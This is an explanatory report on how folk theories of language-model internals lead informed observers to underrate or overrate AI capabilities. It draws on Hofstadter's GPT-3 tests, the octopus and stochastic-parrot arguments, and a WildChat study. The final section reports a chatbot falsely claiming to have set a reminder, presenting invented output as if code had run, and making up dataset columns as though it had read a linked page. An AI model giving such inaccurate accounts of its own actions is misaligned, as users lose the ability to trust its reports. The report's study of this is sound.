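# How folk theories of model internals mislead informed people who judge what AI systems can do

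## What folk theories of a model's internals are, and how the systems work

A folk theory of a language model is an informal explanation of what happens inside it. For example, people may think that the model looks up its answers, only completes text as a phone keyboard does, remembers the people who use it, or has one part that does the reasoning. Even technically able people rely on such explanations when they judge what a system can do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described putting absurd questions to GPT-3, then OpenAI's publicly available language model, in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, an essay for The Economist in June 2022. When he asked how many parts the Andromeda galaxy would break into if a grain of salt fell on it, GPT-3 replied that the number was infinite. He concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts, only a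 vast amount of absorbed text to draw on, and so had no sense that it was babbling. The same month, in *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a user of the forum LessWrong called rictic instructed the same model to answer "yo be real" whenever a question was nonsense, and it often did. Hofstadter's transcripts were accurate, but even combined with his theory about stored text, they did not justify his conclusion about what GPT-3 could not do.

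### What makes a theory "folk"

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Zhicheng Lin (2026) uses "folk theory" for an intuitive account, often partial and unspoken, that someone uses to make sense of a technology and decide how to act toward it. The term doesn't imply that the person is naive, since a researcher can hold a folk theory alongside a correct technical account. Some of the best-known examples began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots" was shorthand for a critique of the scale of the models, the provenance of their data and the harms of synthetic text, and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy with image compression. In Lin's account, they became folk theories once people detached them from those arguments and used them as general descriptions of what the systems are.

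Folk theories overlap a great deal with mental models, a term used in research on how people use computers. *Who's Thinking?* (2023) defines a mental model as a user's internal understanding of how a technology works. A mental model belongs to one person and may be little more than a set of expectations, whereas a folk theory gives a reason for those expectations and can pass from one person to another. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, analysed focus groups of lay chatbot users and found that they built folk theories from terms like "machine learning", their own experience with chatbots, and analogies to familiar objects.

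This report is concerned less with lay users than with informed observers, who make most of the forecasts, evaluations and judgments of risk that together make up capability assessment. These observers are developers, researchers, forecasters and heavy users who engage with AI technically but did not necessarily build the system they are judging. They have folk theories too. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), an interview study, sorted users' ideas of how ChatGPT produces a reply into "magic", a "super searcher" and a "stochastic parrot". People with the searcher picture expected separate components for understanding the question, gathering information and writing the answer. Those with the parrot picture all had technical backgrounds. They expected a single trained model, which is closer to the truth, but "stochastic parrot" is a slogan and does not explain how the model produces a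 reply.

### From predicting text to running a product

Lin bases a minimal account of these systems on four distinctions: between the training objective and the deployed system, between the probabilities a model has learned and any one sample from them, among three kinds of memory, and between competence at tasks and agency. Folk theories tend to go wrong by missing one of these distinctions.

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network runs the tokens so far through a long series of calculations, governed by its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), to produce a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining consists of showing the network real text and penalising it by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of 0.51, and a probability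 of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, the process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The training objective specifies a score to improve, but not what the network computes to improve it. In Lin's view, "just autocomplete" is therefore a true description of the objective, but people mistake it for a description of the whole system.

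Developers then post-train the model. They fine-tune it on example answers, reward it for outputs that human raters prefer, and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, reward it for answers that a program can check. Many models also learn at this stage to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer and feeds into it. All of this changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, though products may also have separate filters. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Filters on the company's servers cut off or overwrote the official app's replies on politically sensitive topics, but part of the censorship was in the weights, and outside groups had to retrain or edit those weights to reduce it.

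In the last stage, developers put the model inside a harness, the surrounding software that supplies instructions, tools, memory and settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. When such a system runs a web search, the model produces text in a format that the harness recognises as a request. The harness carries out the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues predicting from there. Repeating this loop produces an agent that can work through a long task, even though each call to the model is still next-token prediction. The harness can have a large effect on measured ability. Lin reports that GeneGPT, a system that gave a language model access to genomics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions,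 compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for models without such tools.

### One distribution, many samples

The model outputs a list of token probabilities, and the harness uses it to choose a token. The harness may always take the most likely token, or it may draw one at random, usually after adjusting the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. This makes the output more predictable without changing the model.

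Anyone who pictures a model as a lookup table will be baffled when it answers the same request differently. In the study behind *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024), 73% of the students had heard of GPT-3 or of well-known coding models. Yet most of those who gave examples of how the system worked described a keyword lookup, like the dictionaries (stores of values filed under keys) from their first programming course. The students were frustrated when the code model gave different answers to the same request, which a dictionary would not do.

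A model that solves a problem on 30% of attempts will fail a single trial 70% of the time, but over ten independent attempts it will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, about 97%. A single failure or success is therefore weak evidence of which kind of model produced it. The same problem arose in the argument over GPT-3. One commenter on rictic's post found that GPT-3 dismissed sensible but obscure questions as nonsense. Another reran the questions with the software set to generate twenty candidate answers and keep the best-scoring one. GPT-3 then mostly answered that no record existed, though it did worse on one question, whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla.

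### Three kinds of memory

The information in a model's answer can come from three places. Parametric memory is a compressed, lossy version of the training data, stored in the model's weights. Contextual memory is the text in the current input, up to the limit of the context window. External memory is information that the product stores outside the model, such as notes, profiles or old chats, and inserts into the input when it seems relevant.

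In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a trained model as a function that maps an input x to an output. The function has no memory, so anything new has to be included in x. Keeping the weights fixed is standard engineering practice, but it isn't unavoidable. In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues presented a language model that adjusts its own weights, which they tested by giving it a damaged version of itself to repair. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Stephen Downes (2026) thought the paper might come to be seen as a turning point.

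External memory changes even faster. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement of June 2026, describes three stages of ChatGPT's memory: a list of saved notes from April 2024, a background process that drew on past chats from April 2025, and then a system that keeps revising what it has stored, so that a planned trip to Singapore is later recorded as a past one. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported that the 2025 version kept a detailed summary of earlier conversations and placed it in the context of every new one. When Willison asked for a picture of a dog in a pelican costume, ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the name of a nearby town that had come up in other chats. A year earlier, Willison had written an article correcting the common belief that ChatGPT remembers what people tell it. The article was right when it appeared,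 but the product update made it wrong for paying users. Memory designs also differed between companies. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude retrieved old chats through searches that the user could see, a feature Willison approved of.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot on Monday that their dog is called Juniper, and on Friday asks for the dog's name.

For the name to be in the weights, the provider would have to train a model on Monday's chat and release it by Friday. This is possible in principle, because OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use personal-account chats to improve its models unless the user switches this off. But four days is far too short, and a name that appears once might leave no usable trace anyway. By contrast, if the user had mentioned a public fact on Monday, such as the capital of Peru, the model would get it right on Friday without any record of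 the conversation.

If the user returns to Monday's chat, the harness sends the earlier messages along with the new question, so the name is in the context. The sentence about Juniper then makes "Juniper" by far the most likely answer. In a very long chat, however, the harness may drop or condense the early messages to fit the context window, and the name can be missing from the input even though the user can still scroll up and read it.

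In a new chat, the answer depends on external memory. If the product saved the name, the harness inserts it and the model reads it like any other text. This can lead to different errors, because a stored note can be out of date or remain after its source is deleted. In ChatGPT, for example, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a saved memory that came from it.

The name may also be unavailable to the model, because the user had turned memory off or held Monday's conversation in a temporary chat. The response may then be that the name isn't available, or it may be a popular dog's name, which will occasionally be right. A correct answer on Friday looks the same however it was produced, so a user who wants to know its source has to check the product's settings or vary the conditions.

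### Competence, agency and performance

Lin's remaining distinction is less secure than the others. Lin holds that current models have functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, and consciousness. The distinction is useful because evidence about whether a system can do a task does not settle whether it has wishes, or the reverse. But the list of what models lack rests largely on an earlier paper by Lin, and other researchers dispute it. Lin concedes that the framework does not settle whether models really understand or have agency. One of Lin's reasons is that models do not keep learning while in use, but this is a fact about current engineering that work like Fan's could change.

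The distinction between competence and performance, borrowed from linguistics, matters more for evaluation. Competence is what a system is able to do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. Hofstadter observed performance and inferred a missing competence. It is harder to tell how much competence rictic's instruction uncovered. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sensible questions from nonsense, so Davis gave it three options: answer the question, reply "I don't know", or call the question nonsense. GPT-3 did better than chance in a small sample, but Davis judged it unreliable. For example, it answered "I don't know" when asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license.

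A commenter on rictic's post objected that warning a model about nonsense questions greatly reduces the evidence it needs to identify one. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text, so without a warning the model might assign a probability of 1 in 10,000 to meeting one. The warning might raise that to 1 in 3. Reaching 80% confidence that a given question is nonsense would then take evidence about eight times more likely to come from a nonsense question than from a sensible one, and crude cues, such as "Obama" next to "prime number", might supply it. Without the warning, the evidence would have to be about 40,000 times more likely. On this reasoning, rictic showed that GPT-3 could often spot nonsense after a warning, while Hofstadter had shown that it did not do so without one, and these are separate abilities. Commenters later reported that ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's examples without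 a warning.

Similarly, a blogger changed the prompt for GPT-4o and brought its chess play close to that of an older model that had seemed far stronger, as Willison (2024) recounts in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. Test results can also overstate what a system can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in controlled tests and worse in real use, partly because some test questions were already in the training data.

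### How a story leads to a wrong assessment

Inaccurate mental models can lead users to rely on a system too much or too little, according to *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024). A folk theory of a model's internals can do this in three ways.

A folk theory may rule out a capability, so that nobody tests for it. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) were sure that a chatbot's memory ends with the conversation. Users who believe this open a new chat to clear the memory, and they have no reason to check whether anything carried over.

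A folk theory may also assume a capability that the system lacks. One participant in the *"It's a Fair Game"* interviews believed that users' conversations become part of ChatGPT's knowledge base. Someone who believes this and corrects one of ChatGPT's errors will expect the model to stop making it within days, for all users.

A folk theory may also lead someone to run a test that doesn't isolate the skill in question. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model a bland street photo taken near home in El Granada, California, after switching off ChatGPT's memory features so that it could not draw on earlier chats. The model cropped and enlarged parts of the image for almost seven minutes, then guessed a town about 200 miles away, with El Granada's area as its second choice. Willison later discovered that o3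 had access to a rough location all along, and first attributed this to the search feature, then a month later to past chats. Under either explanation, the test had not isolated the ability to work out a location from a photo. The flawed test still happened to give the right result, because the skill turned out to be real. The model also gave convincing answers for photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires without their location data. In a more careful trial, which Willison (2025) passed on in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*, it narrowly beat a strong player of a location-guessing game over five rounds.

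Observers disagree about which of these errors does the most damage. Some blame dismissive accounts of how models work for making people underrate them. Others blame the assumption that models have memory, understanding and tools for making people overrate them. A third group doubts that anyone should predict capability from mechanism. Observers also disagree about whether the mechanism limits what a model can do, and whether a success or failure reveals a part inside the model. Other disputes are over whether a model's own words or its everyday behaviour show how it works, whether technical knowledge improves judgment, and whether looking inside the network can resolve any of these questions. The answers also affect how people judge risk.

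## The view that dismissive stories lead observers to underrate models

Observers who blame dismissive stories for the worst misjudgments usually accept that the stories contain some truth, and think this makes them dangerous. A language model does predict text one token at a time, its weights do hold a compressed form of its training data, and it does sometimes repeat that data word for word. But "it only predicts the next token" is true whether a model fails or succeeds at a task, so no result counts against it. In their view, the error comes when someone treats the description as a limit and sees no point in testing beyond it. Lin thinks this distorts judgments of risk as well as usefulness, because anyone who regards models as mere parrots will understate the dangers of their unreliability, scale and misuse.

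Lin finds traces of these stories in publishers' rules on AI. The Association for Psychological Science, for example, warns that language models can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this contrasts skill with language and scientific reliability, and ignores whether a system can search the literature and check its claims. PaperQA2, an agent that retrieves and reads full papers, reached 85.2% precision on a set of questions about scientific literature, compared with 73.8% for PhD-level experts who had internet access and up to a week per question set. The warning is still true of many outputs, and Lin does not show that the people who wrote it underrated any particular system.

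### The missing premise

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, named the underlying mistake the "redescription fallacy". They were writing about whether models could have the cognitive capacities that people have, but judgments about tasks often take the same form:

1. The system does nothing except X (for example, predict the next token).
2. X is a simple operation, which people can describe without mentioning thought.
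3. Therefore, the system cannot do Y (for example, find a new proof).

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that nothing made up entirely of X can do Y, however much X there is and however it is organised. This premise makes the argument valid but makes the second premise redundant, since the simplicity of X no longer matters. Millière and Buckner compare the fallacy to arguing that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is only a collection of firing neurons.

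A system's mechanism sometimes rules out an ability. Some older language programs represented each word as a list of numbers, and a sentence as the average of its words' lists. The average is the same whatever order the words come in, which proves that such a program cannot distinguish "a law book" from "a book law", however much text it learns from. Nobody has a comparable proof for next-token prediction in general, because the phrase doesn't specify how the network calculates its probabilities. The network could reach the right probabilities by copying, by rules of thumb, or by working out the answer.

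Millière and Buckner therefore want experiments to replace arguments from first principles. Since the 1980s, some critics had argued that neural networks could not systematically recombine familiar parts into new wholes unless they merely implemented a system of symbols and rules. SCAN, a 2018 test, made part of this claim measurable. Researchers trained networks to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, then tested them on combinations left out of the training. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations. Later networks of the type behind today's language models scored from good to perfect, often after changes to their design or training data. Millière and Buckner call this tentative evidence, because success on SCAN does not show which method a network uses.

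Exposing the fallacy also doesn't show that a model can do Y. Millière and Buckner start by assuming the most dismissive story, that a model is a "Blockhead". The philosopher Ned Block described this imaginary machine in 1981, and it converses by retrieving prepared answers to everything anyone might say. Millière and Buckner then ask what evidence would rule out this assumption.

### The octopus and the parrot

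Bender and Koller (2020) did supply and defend a further premise in *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagined two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It may manage small talk, where a reply only has to fit the conversation. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus can send something B used to write in similar exchanges, such as "Cool idea, great job!" But when a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help.

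Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent it can evoke. Understanding e means recovering i. The octopus has observed many expressions but has no access to the intents, so it cannot learn which intents go with which expressions, however long it listens. The argument rests on what the training data lacks rather than on the simplicity of prediction, so it does not commit the redescription fallacy.

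Bender and Koller's argument is also narrower than people who cite it often assume. They defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They exempted systems that also learn from images, or from data in which people have labelled how one text relates to another. They also accepted that a learner that could recognise unit tests (short programs that pair inputs with expected outputs) could conceivably learn what computer code means. Developers now train assistants on human ratings and automatic checks, and often on images, so the argument does not straightforwardly apply to these assistants.

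Besides their claims about meaning, Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. They also tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" When they had it continue "Three plus five equals" five times, it gave seven, six, ten, five and, once, no number. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM".

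*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment that counts against that prediction. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. At first the network answered every sum in its training data correctly but did badly on sums it had not seen, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After much more training, it was accurate on the unseen sums too. It had learned from strings of symbols alone, so a learner restricted to form can acquire at least one general rule of arithmetic. The experiment does not settle whether such a learner understands numbers in Bender and Koller's sense.

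Bender and Koller also discussed machine translation systems that learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without paired translations. They wrote that if these systems ever matched the ones that learn from pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion about meaning. But they added that accurate translation might not require understanding. Anyone who accepts this can keep the thesis however well the systems perform, but can no longer use it to predict how well they will translate.

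Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, drew on the octopus paper for part of a much broader critique. They objected to the environmental harm caused by large models and to training data too large to document. They also argued that text from the web overrepresents people who already dominate online. GPT-2's developers chose its training pages from links on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men. They used the parrot metaphor to explain why people mistake generated text for communication. A language model, they wrote, works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, and readers supply the meaning.

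"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes harms that mostly depend on machine-generated text being convincing. It warns that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill recruitment boards with plausible messages. It also describes how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them." Calling a model "just a stochastic parrot" to suggest that it is too feeble to worry about nearly reverses the paper's point.

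They did, however, make strong claims about the systems themselves. They wrote that no actual language understanding was taking place, and cited studies in which models lost their high scores once researchers removed superficial cues from the tests. BERT, an earlier Google model, fell to chance on one such test of reasoning about arguments. This is good evidence about BERT, but later models have to be tested separately. They also wrote that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent or in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt the intent, but a much weaker reason to doubt the model of the world, which a network might build simply because it improves prediction.

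### Compression and the lookup table

The third story comes from *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, a February 2023 New Yorker essay by the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of an image's detail, and the software that displays it fills in the gaps. As Willison (2023) summarised the analogy, ChatGPT is a lossy compression of a vast amount of text, and it fills its gaps with grammatical sentences. This neatly explains fluent falsehoods, such as a plausible but wrong date for an event whose exact date was lost.

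*Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, soon suggested a different analogy. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. In this analogy, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and generating text adds randomness back. Text that departs from the original is then another sample from the same source, and may be a good sentence that nobody has written before, whereas any departure in a JPEG is a defect.

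Prediction and compression are two forms of the same problem. A program that uses a model's predictions to compress a text needs about −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. That is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and ten bits for 1/1,024, so better predictions make shorter files. Compression can produce a general rule rather than a blurred copy. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a table of their sums needs an entry for each, whereas the rule for addition takes a few lines. A learner with limited space can therefore save much of it by finding the rule. Sums that were not in a particular model's training data can be used to test whether it has done so.

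People who picture a lookup table go further and suppose that the original text is still in the model and can be retrieved with the right key. Models do memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. Millière and Buckner point to lawsuits, including one by The New York Times, that document long copied passages. They also cite experiments in which researchers labelled huge numbers of items at random and networks still learned the labels, which they could do only by memorising them because there was no rule to find. Bender, Gebru and colleagues add that attackers have extracted personal information from models, and more easily from larger ones.

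A table of stored answers could not do what these systems do, because there are too many possible prompts to store. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or roughly 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of twenty tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each step, there would be 10²⁰ sensible prompts. Google's PaLM 2 was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, according to Millière and Buckner. If each of those tokens began a different sensible prompt, the training data would still contain only about one in 28 million of them, and most real prompts are much longer than twenty tokens.

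Bender and Koller reasoned similarly that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up a meaningful conversation without learning meaning. They overlooked the possibility that it could instead learn general rules from the form of the messages, as the small network did with addition.

The count rules out a pure table, but not a mixture of stored text and shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein answer this more plausible account with an experiment on the board game Othello, where every game starts with one of four moves. Researchers trained a network on written lists of moves from games with three of those openings, and it did equally well in games with the fourth. However, later work suggests that such a network chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few principles, and Goldstein and Levinstein list other tasks on which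 larger models failed to generalise.

Lin thinks people should ask whether any suspicious output really is a copy or near-copy of training text, because most outputs recombine patterns from many sources. The lookup story can also lead people to focus on the wrong risk. In their policies, publishers warn authors about reproduced passages but say less about uncredited paraphrase and borrowed structures of argument, which Lin considers more common.

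Lin similarly argues that the claim that models only give "the average of the internet" confuses the learned distribution with the samples drawn from it. A model that gives "red" a probability of 0.6 and "blue" 0.4 will produce red or blue, never purple. Bland prose usually results from cautious settings and from training that favours safe phrasing, so it is better evidence about the product than about what the model could do. With a program to score its proposals, a model can also reach results that are rare or absent in its training data. AlphaEvolve, which combines language models with this kind of search, worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several. Lin credits these results to the whole search rather than the model alone. Lin also accepts that ordinary use can make writing more uniform, since readers rated stories written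 with AI help as more creative individually but more similar to each other.

### Libraries and librarians

Some scholars have developed a more careful deflationary account, in which language models are "cultural technologies", like libraries and printing presses. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this account "bibliotechnism" and define it as the view that models pass on what people have already written and have no beliefs, desires or intentions of their own.

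Lederman and Mahowald argue that a language model can produce new text and still be like a library, even though libraries do not write books. When a photocopier reproduces a page about Shakespeare, the name on the copy still refers to the poet, because a chain of causes connects it to an author who meant him. Suppose a machine instead takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps in another name from its data. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", is false and perhaps has never been written before, but it is meaningful. Its words and structure both come from human writing. Lederman and Mahowald think that language models do something similar on a larger scale. The models produce intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if they had learned from gibberish. So even someone who thinks of a model as a library has no reason to expect it to produce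 only stored sentences.

Invented names are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it cannot have inherited that reference from the training data if nobody there had used it for him. In their second example, a model draws a picture out of text characters, then names its parts and describes them, so the object itself did not exist until the model drew it. Lederman and Mahowald inferred from other studies that models could do this, and did not report a test.

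The reference might instead come from the raters who shaped the model, its creators, the user or the reader, but Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each suggestion. They consider the reader the most promising, but a theory that lets readers confer meaning may count too many things as meaningful. If a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and used it only on nights before rainy days, an English speaker could learn the next day's weather from it, but the frog would not have said anything. Another possible solution is that models themselves have intentions. This would follow from interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has beliefs and desires if assuming so explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald do not claim that this view is correct. For a capability assessment, it matters more that the model coined a name and kept using it coherently, an ability that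 someone who pictured the model as only a store of old text would not have thought to test.

### The sceptics' reply

Defenders of the original arguments can reply that their critics have changed the subject. Bender and Koller were mainly concerned with what it takes to learn meaning, and they expected language models to be very useful in applications. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend the sceptical position and separate the question of meaning from that of usefulness even more clearly. They argue that words have literal meanings on a given occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models cannot plausibly have.

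Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of a speaker, Sita, who says "A bat is stuck in the window" and means the flying animal, when everyone else can see that the object is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat the sentence was about. If a model produced the same sentence with no intention behind it, nothing would settle which kind of bat it was about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this argument to all words, because the same sounds could belong to many possible languages. Yet they call the usefulness of these systems unquestionable and allow that readers can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from the outputs. Their position gives no reason to expect a model to fail at any task.

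Goldstein and Levinstein address the older arguments by asking whether models represent the world internally, rather than whether their outputs have meaning. These questions are separate, because a person can recite French sentences phonetically without knowing the language and still have beliefs. They reply to the octopus argument that cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain connects a model to cats. A capable enough learner could also form hypotheses about what sort of world produced the text it receives. They reply to the parrot argument that representing the world may be a good way to predict the next word, for instance in a physics textbook. They again cite the Othello network, which was trained only on lists of moves, yet researchers could tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

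These positions conflict less than they seem to. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view on what the octopus can represent, and they find the evidence that models have beliefs and desires inconclusive, partly because small changes in a prompt can change a model's behaviour so much. Their view therefore doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye's premise about intentions. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also write that training on text alone gives a model no information about the things words refer to, and the Othello result makes that general claim hard to accept, at least for the state of a board. They could still answer that carrying information about something is not the same as intending to refer to it.

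The reply therefore defends the argument about meaning, but not the predictions people drew from it, including Bender and Koller's own prediction about simple sums. It also does not establish how often informed observers made such predictions, which only a record of their forecasts can show.

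## The view that assumed memory, understanding and tools lead observers to overrate models

Observers who worry more about overrating models point to their fluent output. A person who answers a factual question in good English usually knows the answer and could check it, and an ordinary program that prints a result has usually calculated it. When a language model produces the same text, people tend to assume it has the knowledge, memory or tools that the person or program would have needed. They may then expect it to do everything else that those resources would allow.

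In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan illustrates the inference with two short conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and he says Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Although it is natural to say that both knew, Bob understood that Alice was asking a question and what she wanted to find out, and he could have looked in an encyclopaedia or argued the point with someone. BOT consists of a model that continues text and software that places a hidden script before Alice's question. The script introduces a conversation with a clever AI agent and gives sample questions and answers, so the most likely continuation is another answer.

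Shanahan does not object when people say their phone "thinks" it is in the car park, because nobody expects more of the phone as a result. People do expect more of language models when they talk about them this way, and Shanahan recommends that they keep reminding themselves how the systems work, to avoid "imputing to them capacities they lack".

In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI abilities are too uneven for an exam to measure by sampling a few tasks. Sampling works for people because their skill at one task is a fairly good guide to their skill at similar tasks. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details in maths problems substantially lowered the scores of every model they tested. In one problem, someone picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are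 rather small, which does not affect the total. That result applies to the models of the time, and Mitchell accepts that AI systems have since helped to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. Mitchell's broader point is that tests such as the bar exam rest on the assumption that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet, so a pass may predict much less about a model than about a person.

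Mitchell also quotes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who study the social effects of computing. They argue that the tasks easiest to turn into benchmarks least resemble professional work, which depends on context. They write that the AI community, by relying on benchmarks, "consistently overestimates the real-world impact of the technology".

Everyday vocabulary may encourage the same inference. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the octopus and parrot papers, objects even to saying that a system makes "mistakes". In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that such words hide the technology's limits. Researchers use them too. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) cites "hallucination" for a confident falsehood and "confused" for inconsistent answers. These are arguments about what the words might do, and we need other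 evidence to learn what people actually expect of a model.

### What programmers asked a chatbot to do

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) looked for such expectations in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that anonymous users had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its harness did little more than pass text back and forth. It could not open web pages, run code, handle images or consult earlier sessions. Any request that depended on one of these abilities therefore assumed something the chatbot lacked.

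The researchers began with 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code. Language models flagged possible cases, with instructions to include doubtful ones. The researchers then removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, and annotated the remaining 754 by hand. They found at least one of eight assumptions in 450 of these, and more than one in a few.

| What the prompt assumed the chatbot could do | Example of a request | Conversations |
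|---|---|---|
| Read web pages | Learn a technique from a linked website | 221 |
| Calculate like a calculator or algebra program | Find the integral of x^(−1/3) from 0 to 27 | 85 |
| Run code | Run a program and test whether it works | 84 |
| Produce images, sound or other non-text output | Make a picture of a horse with three heads | 62 |
| Remember earlier sessions | Repeat a message from a previous session | 8 |
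| Act on the user's computer | Copy code to the clipboard | 7 |
| Know about the latest software | Update code for the newest version of a library | 6 |
| Obey a command to reset the conversation | The single word "clear" | 5 |

The chatbot often failed to correct the assumption. O'Brien and colleagues searched its replies for phrases such as "I cannot" and found an explicit refusal in 138 of the 450 conversations, or 30.7%. The rate was 62.9% for images and other non-text output, 35.7% for running code, 25.9% for calculation and 25.3% for web access. The search found none in the conversations about the latest software or the "clear" command. It missed milder admissions, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher.

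The researchers give examples of the other kinds of reply but did not count them. Some replies came with a qualification, such as a program for extracting data from a website with a note that it might need adapting to the real page. Others substituted a different task, usually by supplying Python code in place of a picture or a number. In others, the chatbot pretended to have done something it had not. One reply confirmed that it had set a reminder for a phone call two days later. Another listed combinations of a user's eleven numbers that added up to 389, under the heading "Output", as if a program had run. The sums were right, but two of the numbers were not on the user's list. Other replies were simply wrong, with no hint of how the model had reached them. In what looked like a homework problem, the chatbot gave the Earth's temperature as about 0.6 kelvin, when the usual answer is about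 255, and the user went on to the next question.

Correct answers could also support the false belief that the chatbot had opened a link. Several users gave it a link to a dataset and asked for a program to analyse the data, which required the column names. For the well-known Titanic passenger dataset, the chatbot used the right names, presumably because they were common in its training data. For a more obscure weather dataset, it invented columns called "Month", "Day" and "Hour". When the program crashed, the chatbot told the user to check whether those columns existed.

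Some assumptions may have recurred because users could not easily tell that the chatbot had failed. O'Brien and colleagues, who used internet addresses as a rough stand-in for people, found that 18% of those who assumed web access did so in more than one conversation. Nobody who asked for an image or other non-text output did so again. Users can see that a picture is missing, but they may mistake a made-up summary of a web page for a real one. However, the researchers point out that people who saw their request fail may have stopped using the chatbot, in which case the logs would contain no repeated attempts.

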